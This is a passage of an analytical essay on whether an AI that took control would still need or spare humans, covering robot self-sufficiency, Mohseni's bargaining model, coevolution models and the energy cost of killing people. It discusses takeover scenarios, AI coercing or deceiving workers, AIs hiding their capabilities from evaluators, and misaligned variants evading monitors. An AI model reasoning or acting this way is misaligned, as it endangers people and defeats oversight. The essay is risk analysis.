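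This is a good argument that people will have valuable work while they are in charge. Someone has to judge whether the AI did what people wanted, and people have the final word on that. But an indifferent AI in control would check results against its own goals. It would still need to know whether a bridge would stand or a chip would work, but it could find out with sensors and experiments. Human verification is necessary to keep AI useful to people, which is different from keeping it running.

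### Routes to self-sufficiency

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of the research group Forethought describe a possible transition in three phases. They expect AI to direct human workers first, then robots to build more robots and factories without people, and finally machines to manufacture things with atomic precision. People would be necessary only in the first phase. They also discuss whether physical production could eventually double every week, and how natural resources might limit it.

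The timeline depends heavily on how fast the number of robots doubles. Cotra and Lee's debate mentions production of thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. Going from 10,000 robots to 100 million takes a little over 13 doublings, which would take about 13 years at one doubling a year, or about three months at one doubling a week. The 13-year figure fits Lee's estimate that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to at least 100 million affordable robots.

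Robots don't have to be very good to be profitable. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. If the robot were 3 to 10 times slower than the worker, as robots often are, it would pay for itself in 18 to 60 weeks, which is still quick for industrial equipment. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. But the payback calculation leaves out repairs, which Lee thinks could be decisive. A robot that wears out an elbow motor every week may never pay for itself, whereas a human body heals small injuries and can work for decades.

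Cotra and Lee also disagree about whether robots are limited mainly by their hardware or their intelligence. Lee emphasizes how hard it is to match the human hand's many touch sensors and precise movements, while Cotra thinks the bigger limit is robots' ability to decide what to do. Some industry executives share her emphasis. Fortune (2026) reported their view that videos of backflips are misleading and that the important advance is robots thinking for themselves, which is bringing them closer to opening doors and climbing stairs. If Cotra is right, the rapid progress of AI in research should carry over to robots fairly soon, whereas Lee's view implies that smarter AI will still have to wait for better hardware.

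AI might not need humanoid robots. Cotra suggests that a superintelligence could direct people and existing robots to develop tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological, and so do without most of today's industrial equipment. Lee agrees that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way to keep itself running without people, but he thinks it could take decades.

Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee's median forecast is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never does. The evidence from 2026 supports Lee's view that robots are still unreliable outside controlled settings. But it only weakly supports a forecast as long as 50 years, because AI could do much of the research needed to improve robots.

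### Who would dependence protect?

Cotra thinks an AI could take control and stay in power while people still did essential physical work. It would have to avoid killing everyone while it still needed their work, but it wouldn't have to leave people in charge, because it could pay, deceive or threaten workers.

AI's need for workers also gives it no reason to keep everyone alive. Lee imagines an AI running a whole society through workers who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions exactly. He thinks this could be possible at least a decade before robots replace people completely. The workers would need little training, because the AI would supply the knowledge. Lee expects such a society to need tens of millions of people. Cotra thinks that, with millions of robots, a few thousand people might be enough.

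Even 80 million people would be only 1% of the world's population. The AI would also need people to feed and care for its workers, unless machines did that too, but it could let everyone else die. The survivors might not live well, since people who spend their days following instructions from an earpiece can't choose their own goals.

How long AI depends on people also affects who survives. If an AI expected to need workers for 50 years, it would have to let people raise and teach children to replace those who grew old. If it expected to need them for only ten, it could rely on adults who were already working and would have no practical use for most children.

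The fewer workers an AI needs, the more easily it can control them. Tens of millions of people spread around the world could do enormous damage by refusing to work. Cotra warns that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, volunteers or coerced workers might be enough for a takeover. Those workers may then have little bargaining power, even before the AI can replace them all.

A longer-lasting version of the argument is that AI would have reason to keep people as a backup, because they could rebuild the machines if a disaster destroyed them. But they might give the rebuilt AI different goals, so the original AI would have a stronger reason to store copies of itself and spare equipment in several places than to rely on people. At best, the argument supports keeping a small group of people somewhere safe.

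People are also likely to end AI's dependence on them themselves. Cotra expects AI companies, chipmakers and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can, because it will make production faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once AI was capable enough. She also expects a period when AI does most of the work, people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain, and nobody knows whether it could run without them.

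## Can a partnership last once AI no longer needs people?

As long as AI depends on people to keep it running and people benefit from what it produces, each has a reason to look after the other. Some writers hope this will grow into a lasting partnership like those in nature. Biologists call a relationship "mutualism" when both species do better together than they would apart. Peas and beans, for example, feed bacteria in their roots, which supply them with nitrogen. "Symbiosis" is a broader term for any close, long-lasting association between species, including harmful ones, such as a tapeworm in the gut.

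A partner can cheat by taking the benefit and giving nothing back. Species limit cheating by choosing better partners or punishing bad ones, both of which require leverage. Mutualisms often break down when one partner stops needing the other, because the unneeded partner then has nothing to withhold. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (November 2026), Aydin Mohseni uses a mathematical model to work out whether the same would happen between people and AI.

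### Better off than what?

Biologists judge a mutualism by how each species would do if the other weren't there. Bargaining theorists compare a deal with the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails. These two baselines can be very different. Suppose a village uses 100 units of river water a year until a company arrives upstream that can divert 60 of them. Without a deal, the village has 40. If the company offers to leave it 50, the village should accept, but it will still have only half of what it had before the company came.

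Mohseni argues that people could be in the village's position. Bargaining guarantees them only their disagreement point, so they could gain from every deal they made with AI and still be worse off than if AI had never existed.

### How the model works

In the model, people and AI divide one unit of resources, which stands for all the land, energy and materials available. People get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest.

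| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *κ* | Capability: how much the AI achieves of its goal per unit of resources |
| *θ* | Independence: the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without people (0 to 1) |
| *α* | Alignment: the weight the AI gives to human welfare compared with its own goal (0 to 1) |
| *s* | Human productivity: how much good a unit of resources does people, set at 1 before AI |
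| *x*ₕ | The share that makes people as well off as before AI |
| *x̄* | The share that sustains the human labor, institutions and infrastructure the AI relies on |
| *γ* | The damage people can do if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce |
| *δ* | The fraction of their pre-AI welfare that people lose if bargaining fails |

Human welfare is 1 − *e*^(−*sx*), where *s* is people's productivity and *x* is their share of resources. Each extra unit of resources therefore helps people less than the one before. Before AI, people had all the resources and a productivity of 1, which gives a baseline welfare, *b*ₕ, of about 0.63. When AI raises their productivity, the share they need to reach that baseline, *x*ₕ, is 1/*s*. If AI makes people ten times as productive, they need a tenth of the resources to live as well as before.

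The AI produces *κ*(1 − *x*) if people get at least *x̄*, and only *θ* times as much if they get less. It maximizes a weighted average of its own output and human welfare, with weight *α* on human welfare. An indifferent AI has an *α* of zero.

### When exchange is enough

An indifferent AI that took everything and did without people would produce *θκ*. If it gave them a large enough share to keep them working, it would produce (1 − *x*)*κ*. Sharing is better for the AI only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*. The share must also be big enough to sustain human labor and make people better off than before. Exchange alone can therefore benefit both sides only if

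*θ* < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ)

where "max" means whichever of the two is larger. With *s* at 10, people need 10% of the resources. An AI that would keep 80% of its productivity without them would give up to 20% to keep them working, which is enough. One that would keep 95% would give at most 5%, which isn't.

Capability doesn't affect this condition because it multiplies the AI's output equally with and without people. A more capable AI is less willing to share only if it also needs people less. An AI that had only just passed Cotra's adequacy test might have a *θ* of 0.1, so exchange could still work.

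Comparative advantage guarantees only that people add something to what the AI produces, so *θ* is below 1. Living as well as before through exchange alone requires much more, because people must add more than the share of resources they need.

Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give them only their disagreement point or the minimum that kept them working, whichever was better for them. Suppose that minimum is 5% of resources, *s* is 10, and people would lose half their former welfare without a deal. They would stay alive and have work, but their welfare would be 0.39, compared with 0.63 before AI, even if the AI couldn't produce anything without them.

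Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of parameters. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62% of them, but without any alignment, bargaining produced such a deal in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and aren't probabilities. In a simulated transition where the AI's independence and bargaining power rise together, people fall below their old standard of living when *θ* reaches about 0.34, although a better deal remains possible until about 0.67.

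People can also use the threat of damage. This raises the most that an indifferent AI would concede from 1 − *θ* to 1 − *θ* + *γ*. Once the AI is fully independent, only the threat remains, and people need

*γ* > *x*ₕ

With *s* at 10, people would have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of everything the AI could produce. That gets harder as the AI grows. The ability to destroy 20 units of output gives a *γ* of 0.2 against an AI that could produce 100 units, but only 0.02 against one that could produce 1,000. Mohseni doesn't count this as mutualism, because an AI that shared only to avoid damage would do better if people didn't exist. Such an AI would also have a good reason to disarm them.

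### How much would the AI have to care?

If the AI is fully independent and people can't damage it, they can live as well as before only if it cares about them. Giving them the share *x*ₕ reduces the AI's output by *κx*ₕ and gives people a welfare of *b*ₕ. The AI considers this worthwhile only if *αb*ₕ is greater than (1 − *α*)*κx*ₕ. Rearranging gives a minimum for the required alignment:

*α* ≥ *κx*ₕ / (*κx*ₕ + *b*ₕ)

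| Capability *κ* | Human productivity *s* | Share people need *x*ₕ | Output the AI gives up *κx*ₕ | Minimum alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.14 |

The table's figures are lower bounds. If the AI had all the bargaining power, the required alignment of 0.14 would rise to 0.21, and the 0.94 would rise to 0.96. The figures also depend on the units chosen for output and welfare, so how they change matters more than any single value.

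The table shows when growth lets the AI keep people while giving up little. If *κ* rises a hundredfold and *s* only tenfold, people need a tenth of the share they needed at first, but the AI has to care much more about them, because each unit of resources is worth a hundred times as much to it. That requirement returns to 0.14 only if human productivity also rises a hundredfold. Technology would have to keep reducing the land, food and energy that people need as fast as it increased what the AI could do with those resources, but people can't live on ever less food.

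Even the best case requires some alignment. Leaving people a thousandth of all resources is a small sacrifice, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to make it.

The near-perfect alignment in the table's second row depends on the AI having an insatiable goal, and on extra resources becoming ever more valuable to it compared with their value to people. In Mohseni's runs, about 42% of parameter combinations required an alignment of 0.9 or more when the goal's value grew with capability, but none of the same combinations did when its value didn't grow.

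### Which people would have leverage?

The AI could depend on human help without depending on any particular people. Suppose two regions can each supply the chips it needs, and each would have a welfare of 0.3 without a deal. If one asks for 0.5, the other can win the deal by asking for 0.4, and they keep undercutting each other until they ask for only 0.3. Mohseni proves that this happens however badly the AI needs the chips. To avoid it, the regions would have to bargain together.

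If several AIs compete for human help, they bid up its price, but never above 1 − *θ*, which is what the help is worth to them. That limit falls to zero as the AIs become independent of human help, no matter how many of them compete.

A group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere may do well while everyone else does badly. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% of the population controls the inputs the AI depends on. The elite needs no alignment to stay above its old standard of living until *θ* passes 0.92, while the rest of the population already needs an alignment of 0.81 when *θ* is 0.5. The gap comes from assuming that the elite has more bargaining power and less to lose from a conflict. If the rest of the population had the same advantages, they would also need no alignment when *θ* is 0.5.

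### Stopping an AI that will need people less

Mohseni also models the commitment problem between people and a growing AI, assuming people can still halt its development. People would halt it whenever the later deal would leave them worse off than the current one, even if another division would make both sides better off than halting. A binding promise would avoid this waste, but the AI might later outwit whoever had to enforce it.

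Enough alignment would also avoid the waste, but moderate alignment can make it more common. In Mohseni's example, people halt wastefully in 65% of the later situations considered if the AI is indifferent, 86% if its alignment is 0.8, and none if its alignment is at least 0.998. An AI with an alignment of 0.8 treats people very well at first, so they have more to lose when it becomes independent.

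People also have to know when to halt. If they would stop any AI they knew was highly capable, such an AI does better by appearing weak, provided that hiding its abilities is easy and evaluators are unlikely to catch it. This is true of aligned AIs too, so an AI that hides its abilities isn't necessarily misaligned. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

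### When less aligned AIs spread

An aligned AI that leaves resources for people has fewer left for copying itself. Suppose aligned variants leave people 10% of their resources and misaligned ones leave nothing. If variants grow in proportion to what they keep, misaligned ones spread unless penalties take at least 10% of their resources on average. If monitors catch 30% of misaligned variants and take half the resources of each one caught, the average loss is 15%, and misaligned variants die out. If they get better at hiding and only 15% are caught, the average loss falls to 7.5%, and they displace the aligned ones.

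The penalty could come from developers who retire a model or customers who stop using it. After a loss of control, it would probably have to come from other AIs. That creates a tipping point, because fewer honest monitors remain to impose it as misaligned variants multiply. In this example, with a penalty that starts at 15%, misaligned variants die out if they make up less than a third of all AIs and take over if they make up more.

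Some AIs might still care about people, but each would prefer that another AI support them. An AI that gives people less also grows faster. Mohseni proves that even one insufficiently aligned AI with some resources would eventually bring people's share down to *x*ₕ or lower, erasing everything they had gained from AI. A single well-aligned AI therefore wouldn't be enough to protect those gains.

### What Mohseni proves and what he assumes

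The proofs show only what follows if an AI becomes independent. Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, *θ* rises, *γ* falls, and both the AI's bargaining power and the losses people would suffer in a conflict increase. If new kinds of work that only people could do kept appearing, *θ* might stay low enough for exchange to continue. The evidence on robots and supply chains gives good reason to expect *θ* to rise, but doesn't show when.

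The result about misaligned variants depends on a separate assumption that AIs spread faster when they keep more resources. That seems reasonable for AIs competing freely, but while developers remain in control, they can choose which models to copy based on other qualities.

The model also allows for an AI that no longer needs people and leaves them alone. If the AI could get everything it wanted without touching what people had, *δ* would be zero and people could live as they did before AI, though the partnership would be over. But they would be worse off if the AI outbid them for land and energy, even if it never attacked them.

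In the main model, people's welfare depends only on resources. In an extension, people also value being able to correct the AI, so those who had lost control might be worse off than before even with plenty to consume. Because correction could change the AI's goal, the AI must be somewhat aligned to accept it, even if that goal is easily satisfied. More effective correction requires more alignment.

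### Partners that became unnecessary

Some partnerships between very unequal organisms have lasted a very long time. Mitochondria, which provide energy in the cells of animals, plants and fungi, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Karnkowska and Hampl (2016) explain in *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* that 1,000 to 3,000 of the bacteria's genes disappeared or moved to the host cell's nucleus as the partnership developed. Mitochondria survived, but the host now has the genes for most of their proteins.

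Some single-celled organisms that live with little oxygen have reduced mitochondria that produce no energy. Most still need them to assemble essential clusters of iron and sulfur. The human parasite *Entamoeba histolytica* seems to assemble its clusters elsewhere, but it still has remnants of mitochondria, probably because they make sulfur compounds it needs to form cysts.

*Monocercomonoides*, which lives in animals' guts, has no mitochondria. It acquired bacterial genes for assembling iron-sulfur clusters another way, in the main body of the cell. A relative, *Paratrimastix pyriformis*, has similar genes but still has a reduced mitochondrion, so the replacement was probably available before *Monocercomonoides*' ancestors lost theirs. In *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* (2023), Novák, Treitli and colleagues found no sign of mitochondria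 in any of the three species they examined from the same group, and dated the loss to about 100 million years ago.

These cases fit Mohseni's argument fairly well. A host can keep a partner for one small but essential job, and lose that partner once something else does the job. People might likewise be safe for a long time if AI needed them for one thing it couldn't replace.

Karnkowska and Hampl emphasize that such losses are extremely rare. *Monocercomonoides* was the only organism then known to have lost its mitochondria, and they cite just two well-documented losses of plastids, the group of structures that includes chloroplasts. But evolution depends on a useful gene turning up, whereas an AI or a company can deliberately search for a replacement. The rarity of these losses is therefore only weak evidence that people would be hard to replace.

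Domestication is another example of an unequal partnership. *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* (2020) describes it as a specialized mutualism in which one species gives another prolonged support in exchange for a predictable resource or service. Domestication can be unintentional and also occurs between non-human species. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (2025) discusses the old question of whether grasses domesticated people rather than the reverse, since crops spread across the world with human help.

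Biologists generally judge success by survival and reproduction, and by that measure wheat and chickens have done extremely well under domestication. Mohseni's model uses welfare instead. Domesticated people, like farmed hens, could be numerous and still live badly, and the AI could stop keeping them, as owners stopped keeping horses.

### Could natural selection favor helpful AI?

Mohseni's result about variants suggests that selection works against AIs that help people. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) identify conditions under which selection could favor such AIs. They call an AI aligned if its behavior benefits people, whatever its goals, so even an AI that is indifferent to people could count as aligned.

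Copies of an AI share software and hardware, so one failure can disable them all, and people do much of the work of restoring them. Suppose people restore only the copies that have helped them. A family of AIs in which some copies help people would then grow a little more slowly in normal times than a family that never helps, but it would survive shared failures, while the other family would die out at the first one.

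This may produce little help. Suppose each generation of AI has a 2% chance of a shared failure and helping takes 10% of a copy's resources. Selection then favors families in which at most 20% of the copies' activity helps people (0.02 divided by 0.10). By Lo and Zhao's formula, selection wouldn't favor helping at all unless people could recognize the helpful copies well enough to restore more than about 86% of them and less than 14% of the others.

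AIs' incentive to help people also disappears if AIs can repair themselves well enough. In the same example, selection stops favoring help once AIs' own ability to recover reaches about a fifth of what people provide, even if people choose perfectly which AIs to help. AIs might reach that point by putting resources into repair, or by multiplying until people could give each one only a little help. People might also stop checking which AIs were helpful, because everyone benefits from helpful AIs, even those who leave the checking to others.

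In the model, AIs that depend entirely on people for repair can't drive the human population to zero. As the population shrinks, people repair fewer AIs, so failures reduce the number of AIs and the harm they do declines. This protection applies only to harm that grows with the number of AIs per person. It wouldn't stop an AI from killing everyone at once.

When AIs can repair themselves, the outcome may depend on luck. People prevailed within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 simulations run from the same starting point. Lo and Zhao show two runs in detail. People prospered in the run with five shared failures in the first human generation and declined toward extinction in the run with only one. The extra failures slowed the AIs down while the human population was growing, giving people time to become more useful to them.

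Good behavior that people establish in AI through control may also fade after they lose that control. Suppose helping people takes 5% of an AI's resources, human support no longer favors AIs that help, and AI goes through 50 generations in one human generation. Over that human generation, the ratio of fully helpful AIs to those that never help would typically fall to about 8% of its starting value.

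Lo and Zhao don't offer these numbers as forecasts. Nobody can yet estimate with much confidence the chance of shared failures or the resources an AI gives up by helping people, and the paper assumes AI's effect on human population growth instead of deriving it. Their most useful addition to Mohseni's argument is that an AI that depends on people doesn't necessarily benefit from treating them well. If people keep every AI running regardless of how it behaves, the AIs that devote nothing to people still have the advantage.

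### Would human institutions still serve people?

Institutions might also stop serving people they no longer need. As Mohseni explains, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labor and thought. A government that needs workers, soldiers and taxpayers has to keep enough of them healthy and cooperative. If AI did all the work and produced all the revenue, the government could neglect its citizens and still function. Kulveit and colleagues call people's loss of influence gradual disempowerment, and it could happen without any AI trying to seize power. States that depend little on taxing their citizens already tend to be less accountable to them.

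*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that this applies to culture, since AI could remove societies' need for customs that keep people alive and productive. But the essay doubts that everyone would lose power. Once wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who could have superhuman AI invest for them. The dozens of people running the leading states and AI companies would also have a strong interest in staying in charge. The essay's rough guess is that the disempowerment of all humans under aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

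That objection is strong if owners can still direct their AI. Mohseni's model then applies to the owners, with *α* as the weight they give to everyone else's welfare. Most people would still depend on owners who no longer needed them. If the owners also lost control of their AI, they would be in the same position as everyone else.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism, that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, losses of influence reinforce one another while hardly anyone fights back. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organize against it, and perhaps cause major social conflict before the most advanced AI even arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose control quietly. It gives less hope for what happens after control is lost, because strikes don't work if AI no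 longer needs human labor.

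## Are the atoms and sunlight that people use worth taking?

People who had no work to sell and no way to resist might still survive if they had nothing worth taking. In *The Crux List*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether people could survive indefinitely while made of atoms that "the AGIs would not prefer to use for something else", and what advantage would make that true. The answer depends on the AI's goals. Human bodies contain very little matter compared with the planet people live on.

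### How much is there to take?

| What an AI might take | Amount | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Matter in human bodies | 4 × 10¹¹ kg | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ of Earth's mass |
| Chemical energy in human bodies | 4 × 10¹⁸ joules | Sunlight reaching Earth in 23 seconds |
| Chemical energy in all living things | 2 × 10²² joules | Sunlight reaching Earth in 32 hours |
| Power that human bodies run on | 8 × 10¹¹ watts | 5 millionths of the sunlight reaching Earth |
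| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sun's output |
| Earth's mass | 6 × 10²⁴ kg | Half the mass of the rocky planets |

The figures for bodies are based on eight billion people, including children, with an average mass of 50 kilograms. Each body stores about 500 megajoules, mostly in fat and protein, and runs on about 100 watts.

Seen from the sun, 150 million kilometers away, Earth is a disc with a radius of 6,400 kilometers, so it catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, put the sun's output at 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so Earth receives the 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts in the table. Eliezer Yudkowsky got the $77 in his comparison with Bernard Arnault by taking the same fraction of Arnault's $170 billion.

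The energy in living things is harder to estimate. They contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, or roughly 1.1 trillion tonnes of dry matter, which would release about 18 megajoules per kilogram if burned. That comes to about 134 megajoules per square meter of land, or about eight times the 16 megajoules of sunlight that an average square meter of ground receives in a day. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares, working from memory, puts the ratio at about ten, which is about right for land.

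Earth's mass is the only large quantity in the table. Earth has only about 0.2% of the mass of the sun's planets, but most of the rest is hydrogen and helium in Jupiter and Saturn. An AI looking for rock and metal would find about half of the four rocky planets' supply in Earth.

### Why human bodies make poor raw material

The argument that an AGI would not prefer the atoms people use to other atoms is strongest for the atoms in their bodies. Human bodies contain about 70 million tonnes of carbon in total, less than people release by burning fossil fuels in three days. They also contain about 24,000 tonnes of iron, which the world's steel mills produce in about seven minutes. Phosphorus is scarcer, but the amount in human bodies is still less than the world's mines produce in two months. Bodies contain hardly any of the silicon, copper and aluminum used in computers and solar panels.

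Bodies are also poor fuel. The 500 megajoules in one body equal about 140 kilowatt-hours, or $14 worth of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If an AI lost even one cheap drone for each person it killed, the drone would cost more than the energy was worth. The AI could get the same energy from coal or desert sunlight without anyone fighting back.

Soares thinks people should take little comfort from how humans treat other animals. He argues that people keep cows partly because they can't yet turn the same matter into anything more useful. If laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply, the number of cows may collapse. A skilled enough AI could likewise rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that doesn't have to be paid.

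But an AI that can build a drone from 50 kilograms of human can presumably build one from 50 kilograms of seawater, air and rock, so it wouldn't need a person's atoms. Having a better worker gives it a reason to stop employing people, but not a reason to use them as material. The substitutes argument therefore succeeds for bodies as long as killing people uses any resources.

The argument that people have too little worth taking is much less convincing for their land than for their bodies. If one person's food grows as efficiently as corn in an ordinary field, solar panels on the land needed to grow it could generate 8 kilowatts of electricity. In about 17 hours, they would produce as much energy as the person's body contains, and they could do so every day. An AI would therefore have far more reason to take the land than the body.

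### How much would an AI gain by killing people?

Soares expects an indifferent AI to kill everyone for the energy in living things, for the sun's light, or to prevent a rival from emerging. None of these reasons depends on human bodies being valuable. The AI could use the extra energy to think faster, design better machines or launch faster spacecraft.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, gave the reply that called the gain from burning the living world a rounding error. He guesses that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion.

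How much the energy in living things would matter to an AI depends on how far the AI has grown. Burning the whole living world would release about as much energy as people use in 32 years at today's rate of about 20 trillion watts. That would be an enormous reserve for an AI that had taken over today's economy, but an AI that collected all the sun's light would receive the same amount in about 50 millionths of a second.

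The early AI would struggle to use this reserve, though. It would have to cut and haul 1.1 trillion tonnes of dry matter, which would take about 120 years at the rate people now mine coal. By the time it had enough machines to do the job in a year, they would probably have given it better sources of energy. It might burn the forests near its power stations early and leave the rest, so Soares's claim about the whole living world seems weaker than it first looks.

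The danger from a rival also shrinks as the AI grows. Soares thinks taking people apart would be easier than monitoring clever opponents who were trying to evade it. One commenter answers that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, and that the guards would use little compared with what human bodies consume. Another suggests simply confiscating everyone's advanced chips.

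If guarding each person took a kilowatt, ten times what a human body uses, guarding everyone would take 8 trillion watts. That is about two fifths of all the energy people use now, but only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the sun's output. An AI that was barely in control might therefore be unable to spare that much power, and might see killing people as the safer choice. But once it had even a millionth of the sun's output, it could guard everyone with about one fifty-millionth of its power.

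As Christiano says, most of Soares's reasons do become negligible for a powerful AI, but an AI exactly indifferent to people would still act on them for even a tiny gain.

### What people need besides their bodies

An AI could kill everyone without touching anyone's body. People need breathable air, food, light and a tolerable temperature all at once, and a large industrial project could disrupt any of these.

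Christiano thinks a ruined climate is a much more plausible cause of death than a Dyson sphere. Pollution could ruin the climate, but heat alone would be enough, since almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. If an AI released heat equal to 1% of the energy that Earth absorbs from the sun, the average temperature would rise by about 0.7°C. That would take about 60 times as much energy as people use now. Using 600 times as much would raise the heat released to 10% and the temperature by about 7°C.

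Energy use 600 times today's is only a little over nine doublings away. The AI's industry would get there in about nine years if it doubled every year, or about nine months if it doubled every month. The extra heat would come from nuclear power or energy beamed down from space, since solar panels on the ground mostly use energy that Earth would have absorbed anyway. An AI that didn't care about the temperature would have no reason to stop until its own machines overheated.

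Building a Dyson sphere wouldn't require any of Earth's matter. Armstrong and Sandberg work out how to build one from Mercury, as a swarm of separate collectors orbiting the sun. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit, would come to about 3.9 kilograms per square meter, far more than thin mirrors need. The builders would start with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury and use the energy from each batch of collectors to launch the next. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, this would take Mercury apart in 31 years, with most of the matter leaving in the last four.

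The swarm would still cut off Earth's sunlight unless the AI left a gap, and Yudkowsky's figure for the light the AI would give up is a minimum. Because the sun is wide, a gap at Mercury's distance would have to be about 850,000 kilometers across for the whole sun to be visible from Earth. About 14 millionths of the sun's light would pass through, 30,000 times as much as Earth catches. In Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault's wealth, that is $2.3 million instead of $77. The AI could recover nearly all the difference by putting more collectors behind the gap to catch the light that misses Earth.

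A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay points out that leaving a gap wouldn't be enough. The collectors would get hot and give off infrared radiation, and a complete swarm would send Earth about as much power as sunlight does now, roughly doubling the total. By the simplest calculation, Earth's average temperature would rise from 15°C to about 70°C. The AI would have to direct the heat elsewhere or shield the planet from it.

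The same physics complicates Soares's claim that Earth would freeze. If the AI's collectors left no gap and gave off their heat evenly, Earth would be dark but might not get extremely cold. It would freeze if the AI stored the energy or beamed it away. Crops would fail in either case, because plants can't grow on infrared.

Lifting Earth's matter into space takes nearly eight times as much energy per kilogram as lifting Mercury's, so an AI would have good reason to start with Mercury. But once it had a complete swarm, taking Earth apart would require only about eight days of the sun's output. Even if just a thirtieth of the swarm's sunlight went into lifting matter, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume for Mercury, the job would take less than eight months. An AI that wanted ever more rock and metal would probably take Earth's eventually.

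Keeping people alive could take far fewer resources than keeping Earth as it is. At the efficiency of a cornfield, feeding eight billion people requires about 0.2% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, or less than a trillionth of the sun's output. Yudkowsky gives an even lower figure, noting that 800 gigawatts would keep every human body running if something wanted to do that. But the less energy people were given, the worse their lives would be. People fed under lamps in sealed halls would survive, but they would lose the forests, weather and open country that many of them value.

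### What would an AI lose by waiting?

Time matters separately from energy and matter because delay causes some permanent losses. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so distant galaxies keep moving beyond the reach of anything that sets out from here, even light. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach. The reachable region shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year, a loss of about three galaxies.

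| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 day | About half a trillionth |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |

The figures in the first two rows come from dividing Ord's yearly figure, and the rest are his own. All of them are based on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on the model, and the limits might not apply if it is wrong.

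Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI down by closer to a month than a year. He adds that people who expect AI to grow as explosively as Soares's colleagues do should expect a delay of hours or days. By Ord's figures, a month's delay loses one part in 60 billion and a day's loses half a trillionth. Christiano's range of a billionth to a trillionth therefore fits the cosmology quite well.

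For an AI with plans on this scale, delay matters much more than Earth's sunlight. Roughly 2 × 10²¹ stars are within reach. Giving up the whole sun forever would lose the AI one of them, the same loss as setting out less than a tenth of a millisecond late. So the main question for such an AI is whether sparing people would delay it.

An AI wouldn't need Earth's matter or sunlight to launch probes to other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that six hours of the sun's output would be enough to send about 1.5 billion probes, two to every galaxy within range, at 80% of the speed of light. Each probe would carry a fusion rocket for slowing down and a 30-gram machine that could copy itself on arrival. If each machine weighed 500 tonnes instead, the launches would take 11,400 years of the sun's output, so the six-hour figure depends heavily on the machines being very small.

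Any delay would come mainly at the start, when Earth is the only material available. Suppose the AI begins in space with a million tonnes of equipment that can copy itself once a month. The equipment would match the mass of Mercury after about 48 doublings, or four years. If the AI stayed on Earth until it had a thousand times as much equipment, it would need ten fewer months in space. It would therefore have reason to grow as large as it could on Earth first, using the mines, factories and power stations people had already built.

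An AI could grow on Earth without making it unlivable. If it stopped at 60 times humanity's present energy use, it would warm the planet by only about 0.7°C. Even if it wasted nine tenths of that energy, it could supply enough in about nine minutes to lift a million tonnes of equipment away from Earth. Building the rockets would take longer, and the AI would have to keep its mines and waste away from farmland, but Christiano's guess of a month looks reasonable given these figures.

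A month's delay would lose a quarter of a galaxy, or tens of billions of stars, though that is a negligible fraction of the total. An AI that valued every star and gave people no weight would consider those stars well worth eight billion lives.

But the same AI might have good reasons to wait. Ord argues that a year's delay is worthwhile if it increases spacecraft speed or the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. The possible improvements are far larger. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes traveling at 99% of the speed of light can reach more than five times as many galaxies as probes traveling at 80%. An AI that spent a few years on better probes could keep Earth livable in the meantime, if doing so didn't slow its research.

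A delay matters far more if the AI has a competitor. Imagine two equally powerful AIs that each double their resources every month. If one loses a month by working around people, it will have half as much as the other from then on. If they eventually divide everything in proportion to their strength, it will get a third instead of half. The delay would therefore lose it a sixth of everything, compared with one part in 60 billion for an AI with no competitor.

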